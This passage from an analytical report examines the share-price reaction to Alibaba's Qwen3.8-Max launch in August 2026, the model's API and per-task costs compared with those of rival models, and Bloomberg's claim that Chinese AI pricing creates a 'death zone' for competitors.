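| Hong Kong, Friday 31 July | HK$117.0 | 119.4 | +2.6% |
| New York, Friday 31 July | $122.25 | 122.3 | +2.4% |
| Hong Kong, Monday 3 August | HK$125.2 | 127.8 | +4.5% |
| New York, Monday 3 August | $127.30 | 127.3 | −0.4% |

On Friday evening the ADS cost 2.4% more than eight Hong Kong shares, and by Monday evening it cost 0.4% less. Hong Kong's 7.0% rise therefore consists of the 2.4% already added in New York on Friday and a further 4.5% that was new on Monday. The ADS rose by almost exactly the same 4.5% in premarket trading, as expected if traders in New York were simply matching the Hong Kong close.

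The result depends slightly on the exchange rate. The new part would be 5.0% at 7.80 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, and 4.4% at 7.85, the weakest rate Hong Kong allows.

Friday's rise in New York probably had little to do with Qwen. Amazon's shares jumped 15% that day after strong results from its cloud business. Alibaba is the Chinese company most like Amazon, as it also combines online shopping with cloud computing. Hong Kong investors knew about Amazon's results before they traded on Friday, but they couldn't know how strongly American investors would react.

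In New York on Monday, Alibaba's shares gained nothing beyond their Hong Kong close, even though the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.13% after President Trump called off planned strikes on Iran. The Nasdaq Golden Dragon China Index, which tracks Chinese companies listed in the United States, rose 0.75%. Alibaba's 4.13% gain beat that index by 3.4 points, close to its 3.5-point lead over Tencent and Baidu in Hong Kong.

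### What a one-day event study can show

An event study is the standard way to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The analyst chooses the date when investors learned the news, estimates what the share would have returned without it, and subtracts that from the actual return. The simplest version uses an index's return that day as the estimate. Many studies adjust the index's return for how strongly the share usually responds to the market, but this would hardly matter here. Even if Alibaba normally moved one and a half times as much as the Hang Seng, its market-adjusted return would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point.

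Whether the result is unusual depends on how much the share ordinarily moves in a day. In the 16 trading days to the end of April 2026, the ADS's daily changes had a standard deviation of about 2.5%, calculated from the price table *Alibaba Group Holdings Ltd ADR (BABA)* on Investing.com. Hong Kong's market-adjusted move of 6.5 points is 2.6 times that. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a move at least that large in either direction would happen about one day in a hundred. The 4.5% move that was new on Monday is 1.8 standard deviations. On the same assumption, that would happen about one day in 14, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

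Both results probably make the day look more unusual than it was. Large share price moves happen more often than a normal distribution predicts, and Alibaba's shares made bigger moves in July than in April. Friday's 5.1% rise in New York was larger than any move in the April sample. The rise on 3 August was big, but Alibaba's shares had moved that much for other reasons only days before.

A more serious problem is that investors already knew a lot about the model. The share price reflected their expectations, so the launch could move it only by being better or worse than expected. If investors thought after the preview that Alibaba was 80% likely to deliver the model it had described, four-fifths of the model's value would already have been in the price, and the launch would have added only the last fifth. For that fifth to explain all of Monday's new 4.5%, worth about $13 billion, the model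 would have to be worth about $66 billion in total, which is far too much for a business with annualised revenue of about $1.4 billion. Either the launch contained a real surprise or other news caused much of the rise.

The launch date is also unclear. Alibaba released a preview on 20 July, opened the hosted model to developers on 3 August and published the weights on 12 August. Raghunath (2026), in *Alibaba Stock Gains After Unveiling Powerful New AI Model*, describes 3 August as an unveiling and places the launch in the following week.

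One way around this is to measure from the last close before the preview to the close on launch day. Alibaba's shares rose 11.2% over those 11 trading days, while the Hang Seng rose between 4.0% and 6.2%, leaving a market-adjusted return of 5 to 7 points. This longer period includes the effect of anything investors learned from the preview, but also the effects of the Apple approval, the Amazon results and other news from those two weeks.

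### What caused the rise

Many reports credit the launch with the whole rise. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 4)* (2026) says the news of Qwen3.8 and QwenWork drove the shares up 7%, and Raghunath takes the rise as a sign that investors saw the model as a real step forward rather than a routine update. The price alone can't show that the launch caused the whole rise, because several other things happened at the same time.

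Most of what Alibaba said about the model on 3 August was already public. On 20 July it had announced that the model had 2.4 trillion parameters and claimed that it could match Claude Fable 5. The Arena ranking was probably the most important new information, because it came from users outside the company. Vey-Sern Ling of the Swiss bank Union Bancaire Privée said after the launch that the gap between Chinese and American AI was "narrowing fast", according to *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap*.

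Citi's analysts noted that frequent new models are pushing companies to choose the best model and price for each task instead of committing to one supplier. This limits how much any one launch can be worth, because Alibaba can win customers from rivals more easily but can lose them just as easily when the next model arrives, as Z.ai's shareholders had seen two weeks earlier.

The promised weights are a weak explanation for the share move. 信報 had already reported in a 20 July headline that Alibaba would open-source the model, so the main news about the weights on 3 August was that they would be available to download the following week. It's also unclear whether giving them away should raise the share price, since other hosts can use them to compete with Alibaba's cloud.

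QwenWork, an office agent that combines three Alibaba products, was newer. Alibaba opened it to public testing on the same day. Its subscriptions offer a more direct route to revenue than a free download, but investors had no sales figures to judge it by. It may have added to the rise, though probably not much.

A reported deal with Moonshot could have mattered more. 曾's evening report mentions press accounts that Moonshot had agreed to use Alibaba's cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a large part of the computing power behind Moonshot's Kimi models. If so, Alibaba would earn money from the success of Kimi K3 as well as from Qwen. A large customer that rents chips is also easier to value than a new model, although the reports gave no price. Neither RTHK nor Sharecast News' *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful AI model yet* (2026) mentions the deal.

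Relief that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, would keep his shares may also have contributed to the rise. He had just announced his divorce, which can force a founder to sell shares, but his spokesperson said that he had no plans to sell and would stay on as chairman. Tsai holds about 270 million shares, worth some HK$32 billion at Friday's price. That is only 1.4% of the company, so the relief probably explains little of a rise worth HK$157 billion.

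However, *港股速报* (曾, 2026) cited only Tsai's statement as company news behind Alibaba's rise on Monday morning. The report, which does not mention Qwen, appeared at 10:03, about half an hour after trading began, when the shares had already been up more than 6%. If Alibaba announced the launch after 10:03, the announcement can explain only about the last percentage point of the rise, though investors might have bought earlier because they expected it. New York's Friday gain was known before Hong Kong opened, and it explains a 2.4% rise without any news about the model.

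Investors may also have been moving money from chip companies to internet companies. RTHK reported that chipmakers fell in a worldwide sell-off of AI-related shares, while Hong Kong's internet platforms rose. An index of Chinese semiconductor companies fell 6.9% that day, and South Korea's main index fell 5.1%. Analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC said some rebalancing was natural after such turbulence. Investors who still believed in AI but thought chip shares were too expensive could buy Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu instead.

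This fits the gains in Tencent and Baidu and the moves in the rest of the Hang Seng. If Tencent also had a weight of 8%, the index's members other than Tencent and Alibaba fell by about 0.4% on average. Good news about the Chinese economy would have lifted more of them, but a survey published that day instead showed manufacturing growing at its slowest pace in four months.

Investors moving out of chip shares can't fully explain Alibaba's rise, though. In New York that night, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index recovered from early losses and closed up 1.05%. If Alibaba had risen mainly because investors were leaving chip shares, it should have lost some of its gain when they returned, but it ended only 0.4% below its Hong Kong close. This is a rough test, because American technology shares rose strongly at the same time and may have supported Alibaba.

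Shares in other AI developers moved in different directions. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer listed in Hong Kong, rose more than 7%, as much as Alibaba, while Z.ai fell almost 5%. If investors had feared that Qwen3.8-Max would take business from smaller developers, both MiniMax and Z.ai should have fallen.

News about Alibaba itself added an estimated 3.5% to 4.5% to its value on 3 August, or roughly $10 billion to $13 billion. The lower figure comes from the comparison with Tencent and Baidu, and the higher one from removing New York's Friday gain. The two adjustments overlap and shouldn't both be subtracted, because those peers probably also benefited from Friday's rally in the United States. The effects of the model, QwenWork and the Moonshot deal can't be separated using daily prices. The model probably contributed the most, since it was the biggest piece of confirmed news, but this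 is a judgement that the share prices can't prove.

### Earlier launches

Alibaba's shares had risen on other Qwen launches, usually by less.

| Date | News | Move in Hong Kong | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Qwen3 versions for Apple devices | +2.3% | During trading |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max-Preview | +4% | High of the day |
| 24 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max and Wu's speech | +9.2% | Close |
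| 20 July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max preview | +5.2% | 1:10 p.m. |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max and QwenWork | +7.0% | Close |

Reuters' *Alibaba climbs on launch of new Qwen3 AI models* (2025) gives the June 2025 figure and reports that the Hang Seng was down 0.2% at the time. Kaohoon International's *Alibaba Surges 4% following Latest AI Breakthrough, Announcing ‘Qwen3-Max-Preview’* gives the 4% for Qwen3-Max-Preview. That 4% is the day's high, which is always at least as large as the gain at the close, so it can make the launch look better than a closing figure would.

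The rise on 24 September 2025 is the best comparison, because it is also a closing figure and followed the launch of a Max model. Alibaba's shares rose 9.2% in Hong Kong that day, and TipRanks' *Alibaba (BABA) Historical Prices* shows the ADS closing 8.2% higher in New York, a much smaller gap between the two markets than in August.

The difference comes from the previous day's prices. In September the ADS had closed 0.5% below the value of eight Hong Kong shares, so the Hong Kong shares had no American gain to catch up with. From that New York close to the next Hong Kong close, Alibaba's value rose 9.8%, more than twice the 4.5% it gained over the same interval in August, even though the September model was weaker. One likely reason for the larger rise is that Wu also promised that day in September to spend more than the 380 billion yuan already planned, which was news about the whole company.

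Alibaba's biggest recent share-price moves have come on days without a major Qwen launch. The ADS rose 12.9% on 29 August 2025, when the company's quarterly results showed faster cloud growth. Investors may have responded more strongly to revenue than to model rankings because revenue is much better evidence of future profit.

The table also makes launches look more reliably good for the shares than they are. Journalists mainly connect a launch to the share price when the price has moved, and most of the hundreds of models Alibaba has released produced no such story. A fair test would list every Max launch in advance and measure the share price move for each from one close to the next, against the same index.

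These gains haven't accumulated either. Alibaba's shares closed at HK$174 after it launched Qwen3-Max in September 2025, and 28% lower, at HK$125.2, after it launched the far more capable Qwen3.8-Max.

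## What Qwen3.8-Max costs to use, and what its rivals cost

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, with cached input at $0.25. During the July preview it charged about a tenth of the normal price, which would be about $0.20 and $0.60 at the launch rates. The dollar prices are for customers served from Singapore. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists them in yuan, at 14.988 for input and 44.965 for output. Customers in mainland China pay less, at 12 and 36 yuan.

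Alibaba charges the same price per token for a short Qwen3.8-Max request as for one that fills the million-token context window. It used to charge more for long requests. For the September 2025 version of Qwen3-Max, customers in mainland China pay 6 yuan per million input tokens on requests of up to 32,000 tokens and 15 yuan on those above 128,000. A flat rate suits agents, because their requests get longer with every step.

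Alibaba charges extra for some tools. Web searches cost $10 per 1,000, according to CometAPI (2026), a company that resells access to models. One search therefore costs a cent, the same as 5,000 input tokens.

### The change from Qwen3.7-Max

For some customers, Qwen3.8-Max's list price was 20% lower than Qwen3.7-Max's, which was $2.50 for input and $7.50 for output. But in mainland China, both models cost 12 yuan for input and 36 yuan for output. The same was true of the service Alibaba Cloud calls "Global" in Frankfurt and Tokyo.

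CometAPI reports that in early August Alibaba was selling Qwen3.7-Max at half price ($1.25 and $3.75). Customers who switched from the discounted model to Qwen3.8-Max at launch therefore paid 60% more per token.

Published prices for cached input on Qwen3.7-Max also differ. The Decoder gives $0.50 per million tokens, and DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives $0.25. Both are right because Alibaba has two kinds of cache, as shown in ModelSmarter's *Qwen3.7-Max*, a copy of the company's price page. The implicit cache works automatically but doesn't guarantee a discount on repeated text. With the explicit cache, the developer marks the text to keep and pays a fee to store it, and later requests can read it more cheaply.

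Both rates fell with Qwen3.8-Max, from $0.50 to $0.25 for the implicit cache and from $0.25 to $0.17 for reading from the explicit one. Storing text in the explicit cache costs $2.50 per million tokens, and the text expires after five minutes unless another request uses it. In CometAPI's example of 50 requests that all begin with the same 100,000 tokens, the explicit cache cuts the bill from $12.50 to $3.58.

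### List prices in August 2026

Suppose a model reads 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a short novel, and writes 20,000. At Qwen3.8-Max's list prices, the input costs $0.20 (0.1 million tokens × $2 per million) and the output costs $0.12 (0.02 million × $6 per million), for a total of $0.32.

| Model | Company | Input, per million | Output, per million | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $10.00 | $50.00 | $2.00 |
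| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 | $1.00 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | $2.50 | $7.50 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $2.00 | $6.00 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.02 |

The Opus 5 price comes from Anthropic's price list, and the Fable 5 price comes from AnotherWrapper's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* (2026), which tracks Anthropic's price page. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a small, cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a new version of it at the end of July. The programmer Simon Willison gives its output price as $0.27, one cent lower than the usual figure, but the job costs just under two cents at either price.

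Compared with V4 Flash, the job costs about 16 times as much on Qwen3.8-Max and about 100 times as much on Fable 5. Gaps this large led to the claim that Chinese models had created a "death zone" for their rivals. But Anthropic also sells Opus 5, which it says comes close to Fable 5 on many tasks at half the price, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026).

The price gap is also wider for jobs that produce a lot of text or reasoning than for jobs that mainly involve reading. Fable 5 costs five times as much as Qwen3.8-Max for input but more than eight times as much for output, because Anthropic charges five times its input price for output and Alibaba charges only three times.

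Batch discounts make less difference. Both companies halve their prices when a customer submits many requests together and accepts slower answers, although Alibaba does this only on some models. Customers can't combine Alibaba's batch discount with its cache discount, so an agent that repeatedly reads the same text may save more by using the cache.

### Cost per task

The example job assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, but in practice they differ widely. Artificial Analysis takes this into account by publishing the average cost of a task on its Intelligence Index. The August figures were:

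| Model | Company | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $3.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $2.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $1.86 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $1.13 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $0.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $0.57 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | $0.54 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | $0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | $0.03 |

Qwen3.8-Max looks like much less of a bargain when measured per task. Fable 5 cost 6.3 times as much as Qwen3.8-Max on the example job but only 2.8 times as much per task. Kimi K3 cost about a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max and scored slightly higher. Qwen3.8-Max cost 16 times as much as V4 Flash on the example job and about 40 times as much per task.

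The Chinese models in the table also aren't all cheaper than the American ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 cost about a third as much per task as Qwen3.8-Max and scored only one point lower, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

Qwen3.8-Max cost about 2.1 times as much per task as Qwen3.7-Max, even though its list price was 20% lower. If the mix of input, cached input and output stayed the same, it used about 2.6 times as many tokens (2.09 ÷ 0.8). The true increase was probably larger, because much of the extra text was repeated input and Alibaba had halved the price of the implicit cache.

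On long agent jobs, Qwen3.8-Max uses far more input tokens than output tokens. When Artificial Analysis ran the September revision through its rebuilt index, the model took in 14.6 billion tokens and produced 151 million, a ratio of about 97 to one, compared with five to one in the example job. Even if all the input had qualified for the $0.25 cached rate, it would have cost about $3,650, while the output would have cost about $900. The average task on the rebuilt index cost $10.03, but that index uses different tests, so this doesn't mean the model became nine times as expensive after August.

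The price of cached input can therefore matter more than the two headline prices. Suppose an agent works for 64 steps, the number Qwen3.8-Max averaged on GDPval-AA, and each step adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation. The host receives 10.4 million input tokens, but only 320,000 of them are new. At the full price, Qwen3.8-Max's input would cost $20.80. If the host charges the cached rate for all the repeated text, the input would cost $3.16, with $0.64 for the new text and $2.52 for the repeated text.

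Anthropic's September price list has the same rate of $0.25 per million tokens for cached input on Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, and a rate of $12.50 per million for storing new text. Input for the same 64 steps would cost $6.52, of which $4.00 is for new text and $2.52 is for repeated text. Fable 5.1's normal input price is five times Qwen3.8-Max's, but its input bill for this job is only about twice as high, though including output would widen the gap.

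Cost per task still leaves out failures. A buyer has to pay for unsuccessful attempts, and often for someone to check the results. If checking each attempt takes $10 of an employee's time, a model that costs $0.03 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs about $20 per accepted result, because each success takes two attempts on average. A model that costs $3.15 per attempt and succeeds two-thirds of the time also costs about $20. The success rates are invented, but the calculation explains why some companies pay a hundred times more for a model. When software can check the answers, the cheaper model costs far less per accepted result.

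Speed can matter as well as price. The September revision of Qwen3.8-Max took 43 minutes per task on the rebuilt index, compared with a median of about 12 minutes for comparable models.

### Why the prices are so low

Qwen3.8-Max saves a lot of computing by activating only a small part of the model. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Qwen3.8-Max needs about 190 billion operations per token. Using all its parameters would take 25 times as many.

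In practice the saving is less than 25-fold, because the host still has to keep the whole model in memory. Large hosts spread this cost by serving many customers at once. A chip often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them, and one fetch can serve every request in a batch that needs the same expert. With 512 experts per layer, a host needs a lot of traffic to keep them all in use, which favours big cloud providers such as Alibaba.

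Qwen3.8-Max's attention design needs less computation and also saves memory in long conversations. Standard attention must store a record of every earlier token, so the memory needed for each user grows with the conversation. Three-quarters of Qwen3.8-Max's layers instead compress the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. A server can therefore handle more long conversations at once, which matters a great deal for agents.

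V4 Flash is cheap mainly because it is small. It has 304 billion total parameters, about an eighth as many as Qwen3.8-Max, and Willison reports that the download is 167 gigabytes. It is more efficient than Qwen3.8-Max but also weaker, scoring 50 on the Intelligence Index, several points lower.

Alibaba publishes a profit margin for its cloud division but not for individual models, so it is unclear how much it earns at $2 and $6. Artificial Analysis lists the downloadable version at the same prices, above the medians of $0.53 and $2.10 for other large open-weight models. Many of those models are much smaller and cheaper to run, but the comparison gives no sign that Alibaba was selling far below the running cost.

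Alibaba temporarily priced the July preview at a tenth of what it later charged. The preview would have lost money unless running the model cost less than that, which is hard to believe. The temporary half-price offer on Qwen3.7-Max may also have lost money, depending on the normal profit margin.

Even a price that covers the cost of running a model may not cover the cost of training it. Alibaba can accept such a shortfall for a while because its shopping sites still bring in most of its profit. A start-up that only sells models is less able to do so.

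### Running the model without Alibaba

Running the downloaded model means loading its 2,400 gigabytes into memory. That would fill 18 Nvidia H200 chips, which are widely used for AI and have 141 gigabytes each. A typical server holds eight of them, so in practice the model needs three servers, which also need spare memory for the conversations. Compressing each parameter from one byte to half a byte reduces the model to 1,200 gigabytes, still slightly more than one server can hold, and may make its answers worse.

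If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, three servers with 24 chips in total would cost $72 an hour, or about $52,000 for a 30-day month, whether or not anyone used them. At Alibaba's price of $0.32 for the example job, the same money would pay for about 162,000 jobs a month, or 5,400 a day. A company with less work than that would spend less by paying Alibaba by the token, even before counting the engineers needed to keep the servers running.

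The software is easier to obtain. Qwen says the weights work with vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for serving models. It recommends its hosted service to users who don't want to maintain the infrastructure.

Privacy is a better reason than price for most companies to avoid Alibaba's service. A bank or hospital can run the model on its own machines, or choose a host that promises not to keep customers' data. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* expects most developers to benefit from the open weights indirectly, through competition between hosts and through smaller models.

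One of those smaller models, Qwen3.8-27B, runs on a good consumer computer and accepts images as well as text. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, against 58 for Qwen3.8-Max. Its licence, Apache 2.0, has none of the revenue limits that Alibaba put on the larger model. It is the realistic choice for someone who wants to run Qwen at home or in a small office.

### Qwen prices in December 2026

Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, 25% less than Qwen3.8-Max. The cached rate fell by 70% to $0.075, according to Schock (2026), in *Qwen4-Max*. The example job costs $0.24 on Qwen4-Max and $1.60 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Qwen3.8-Max is still on sale at its August price.

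The price cut closely matches the reduction in the model's active parameters. Schock reports that Qwen4-Max has 71 billion active parameters, 25% fewer than the 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max, though both models have 2.4 trillion in total. Alibaba may simply have passed on the saving in computing, which could have left its margin unchanged.

Alibaba Cloud made a smaller cut of about 17% in mainland China, from 12 and 36 yuan to 10 and 30. The table shows the cost of the example job in yuan at standard prices, using the higher rate for longer requests for Qwen3-Max.

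| Model | Launch | Mainland China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.80 | 3.52 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 1.92 | 3.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 1.60 | 1.75 |

In just over a year, the price of using Alibaba's best model for this job fell by half in Singapore but by only 11% in mainland China. Singapore customers paid almost twice the mainland price for Qwen3-Max, but they pay only 9% more for Qwen4-Max. Alibaba has therefore cut prices mostly where it competes with American companies. In mainland China, the list price of its best model barely changed until November.

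The cost per task probably fell by more than the list price. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that the average cost of a task on Work360, Alibaba's own test of professional work, fell 58%, from 26.58 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max to 11.16 yuan with Qwen4-Max. For the same performance, Qwen4-Max used 24% fewer tokens at its highest reasoning setting and 35% fewer at the next one down, according to 杨's *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (2026).

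A 25% price cut and 24% fewer tokens would together lower the cost by only 43%. Most of the remaining saving probably comes from the cheaper cache, which matters a lot for agents. Alibaba designed and ran the test, so the 58% figure is weaker evidence than Artificial Analysis's figures.

Qwen4-Max is still not a frontier model. Schock gives it 43 points on the current Intelligence Index, nine more than the September revision of Qwen3.8-Max, but the leading American models score between 60 and 65.

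Alibaba also sells much cheaper models, such as Qwen3.8-Flash, which costs $0.15 for input and $0.47 for output, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The example job would cost about 2.4 cents on Qwen3.8-Flash, close to its cost on V4 Flash at August prices. Qwen3.8-Max Prime, a premium version of the August flagship, costs $4 for input and $12 for output, twice the price of the ordinary version.

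On 4 December Alibaba released the weights of a small Qwen4 model with 35 billion parameters, which it hosts for $0.06 and $0.36. By the next day nine providers offered it, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Qwen4 35B A3B API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Venice charged $0.04 and $0.30, and PrimeIntellect had a "flex" service at half Alibaba's price. The same site listed only Alibaba as a provider of Qwen4-Max at launch. Alibaba has not released that model's weights.

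## The claim that Chinese models create a pricing "death zone"

A Hoover Institution news list shows that Bloomberg's 4 August story ran under the headline "China's AI Blitz Creates 'Death Zone' for Rival US Model Makers". The Los Angeles Times has also been credited with the story. But Business Standard, The Next Web's *The ‘death zone’* (2026) and Sunil (2026), in *Chinese AI advances create ‘death zone’ for US rivals*, all credit only Bloomberg, so this report follows Bloomberg's wording.

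### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's opening sentence refers to "what's been described as a death zone" but doesn't say who described it that way. Developers were already using similar language. AINews (2026), a newsletter that summarises online discussion of AI, reported on a popular Reddit thread which claimed that DeepSeek V4 Flash had created a "kill line" on an Artificial Analysis chart.

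The story uses "death zone" in two ways. In the opening, it is the position of any company with neither frontier technology nor extremely low prices. Later, the "DeepSeek death zone" is the area of the Artificial Analysis chart for models that cost more than DeepSeek's for the same ability, or offer less ability for the same price. Bloomberg expected this to hurt mid-market companies most, because they would have to cut prices or spend heavily on better models.

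Alibaba's launch prompted the story, but DeepSeek's model, not Qwen3.8-Max, sets the boundary of the zone. Bloomberg says that Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 all sit above that boundary. Bloomberg doesn't single out American companies in the passage about the chart. Later in the story, it separately discusses the threat to OpenAI and Anthropic, which is about whether they can keep charging high prices.

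Other outlets soon blurred these points. The Next Web described the zone as a squeeze on American companies in the middle of the market, but concluded that it was a place on a curve and "not a country". *中国模型集体出击，美媒：美国同行面临“死亡地带”* (央视新闻, 2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, replaced Bloomberg's unnamed source with "the industry" and left out Bloomberg's warning that Chinese companies were giving up their own profits. Sunil stayed closest to the original by describing pressure on mid-tier developers.

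### Which models were in the zone

The chart compares each model's average cost per task with its score on the Intelligence Index. If *c* is the cost and *s* the score, a model is in the death zone of a reference model R when:

*c* ≥ *c*(R) and *s* ≤ *s*(R), and at least one of the two is not a tie

In other words, the model costs at least as much as R, is no more capable, and is worse on at least one of the two measures. Economists say that R dominates such a model. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, the dotted line on the chart.

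Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, describes the chart as it looked on 31 July. The vertical axis shows scores from 20 to 65, and the horizontal axis shows costs from 2 cents to $3 on a logarithmic scale. V4 Flash is alone near the left edge, at about 2.8 cents and 50 points, and its death zone is everything below it and to its right.

The top of the zone rose by ten points when DeepSeek released the new version of V4 Flash. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the April version scored 40 points at the same token prices. Much of the cost advantage came from cached input, for which DeepSeek charged 2% of the normal input price and most of the industry charged 10%.

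Five other models show where the boundary fell:

| Model | Company | Cost per task | Score | In V4 Flash's zone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $3.15 | Above 50 | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $1.13 | 56 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, highest effort | OpenAI | $0.07 | 51 | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | About $0.30 | Below 50 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | DeepSeek | $0.05 | 44 | Yes |

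Fable 5 cost about a hundred times as much as V4 Flash but was outside the zone because it scored higher. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were outside it for the same reason. The two models inside the zone in this table are both Chinese, and one was DeepSeek's own flagship.

Some American models were in the zone or on its edge. OpenAI lets customers choose how much reasoning Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, does. Hacker News users read the figures for the lower settings off the chart as 49 points for 4 cents and 46 points for about 3 cents. Both are in the zone, the second only barely. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the same rounded score as V4 Flash and cost at least 40 cents, so whether it is in the zone depends on the unrounded scores. Willison lists it among the models that beat V4 Flash.

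Any model can serve as the reference, and the choice changes which models fall in the death zone. Qwen3.8-Max was outside DeepSeek's zone but inside Kimi K3's, since Kimi K3 cost a quarter less and scored slightly higher. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was inside Luna's zone, at least on rounded scores, because both models scored 51 points but GLM-5.2 cost 57 cents per task and Luna cost 7. On this measure, an American company was undercutting one of the Chinese models that Bloomberg named as a threat.

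### What the chart leaves out

Bloomberg's advice that companies in the zone "might as well not try" is too strong. Commenters in the Reddit thread pointed out that most models on the chart were already dominated by another model before V4 Flash arrived, and customers were still using them. Speed, privacy and how well a model suits a particular job also affect which model customers choose. The commenters also asked whether the cost included failed attempts.

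V4 Flash has some weaknesses that an average score doesn't show. On Artificial Analysis's general knowledge test, it answers 37% of questions correctly. It answers 84% of the rest incorrectly instead of declining, so it is wrong on about 53% of all questions (0.84 × 63%). Qwen3.8-Max gets fewer right, about 31%, but by the same calculation it is wrong on only 28%. V4 Flash also scores 31% on the simulated banking test, compared with 51.3% for Qwen3.8-Max, and it can't take images.

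The three-cent cost also applies only to DeepSeek's own service. One Hacker News user, who codes with V4 Flash every day, found it far more expensive through hosts that promise not to keep customers' data, and blamed poor caching. Another complained that DeepSeek doesn't let customers opt out of having their data used for training. These are individual reports, but a business, such as a bank, that can't send its data to DeepSeek should compare its options with the price at a host it can use. At that price, the death zone may be much smaller.

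### DeepSeek's price rise

The boundary in Bloomberg's story lasted less than two weeks after publication. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised V4 Flash's output price from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 at other times, according to Fortune (2026). It had warned customers of an increase the week before.

DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* gives the models' new positions on the chart as 11 cents per task for V4 Flash and 5 cents for Luna, with both scoring 52 points. V4 Flash, which had defined the death zone, was now in the one defined by Luna because it cost more for the same score. If the 11 cents assumes peak prices, V4 Flash would cost about 5.5 cents at other times, roughly the same as Luna. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in China, so US customers working normal office hours would usually pay the lower rate.

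Compared with Qwen3.8-Max, V4 Flash's July price looks unusually low, even for such a small model. V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion. If DeepSeek had charged as much per active parameter as Alibaba, V4 Flash's output would have cost about $0.82 per million tokens ($6 × 13 ÷ 95). That is almost three times the July price and close to the new price, which averages $0.85 over a full day. The comparison is crude because computing costs depend on more than active parameters, and it doesn't prove that DeepSeek was losing money in July. But it suggests that the three-cent task price was more likely an introductory offer than a permanent feature of Chinese AI.

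A "death zone" based on a single model can therefore disappear when one company changes its prices. The broader pressure on prices can continue if another cheap model takes that model's place, as Luna did here. But Luna is an OpenAI model, which doesn't fit the claim that Chinese companies are making it impossible for American ones to compete.

### A broader definition

On 21 August, Minevich (2026) used the phrase much more broadly in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*. He applied it to models, products and companies' plans for using AI, and included anything "neither clearly the best nor clearly the cheapest". The Next Web had interpreted the phrase in much the same way on the day of the Bloomberg story.

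This definition includes models that are sensible purchases. Suppose one model costs 3 cents and scores 50, another costs $3 and scores 62, and a third costs 50 cents and scores 60. The third is neither the best nor the cheapest, but it gives most of the best model's ability for a sixth of the price. It is on the Pareto frontier, and many customers would choose it. Minevich's definition still puts it in the death zone, along with Qwen3.8-Max and most of the other Chinese models that are supposed to have created the zone.

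Minevich has a better case about companies that buy AI. He says many large firms signed a contract with one American lab in 2024 and have since sent all their work through it, including simple jobs that a much cheaper model could do. He recommends sending hard or sensitive work to the best models and routine work to cheap open ones, which he says cuts costs by 60% to 90% on most of a company's work. This is good advice for a company with a lot of routine work, but it doesn't require the middle of the market to disappear. A company that chooses a model for each job might well choose a mid-priced one for jobs of medium difficulty.

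Minevich is also a strategic partner at the venture capital firm Mayfield, and he advises and holds shares in start-ups in Silicon Valley and Europe. Start-ups that build on other companies' models benefit when those models get cheaper, and he recommends that companies stand out through their data and applications instead of their models. His prediction that the middle "does not survive 2027" could still be right, but it is an opinion, and he offers little evidence for it beyond usage figures from one platform.

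### The argument about pricing power

Bloomberg's separate point about OpenAI and Anthropic is more important than the chart, because it could apply even to models outside the zone. Pricing power is a company's ability to charge well above its costs without losing too many customers. The full argument has four steps:

1. Chinese models are close enough in capability to replace American ones for much of the work.
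2. Customers will switch to them to save money.
3. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to cut prices to keep those customers.
4. The two companies' valuations depend on high profit margins, so lower prices would make them worth much less.

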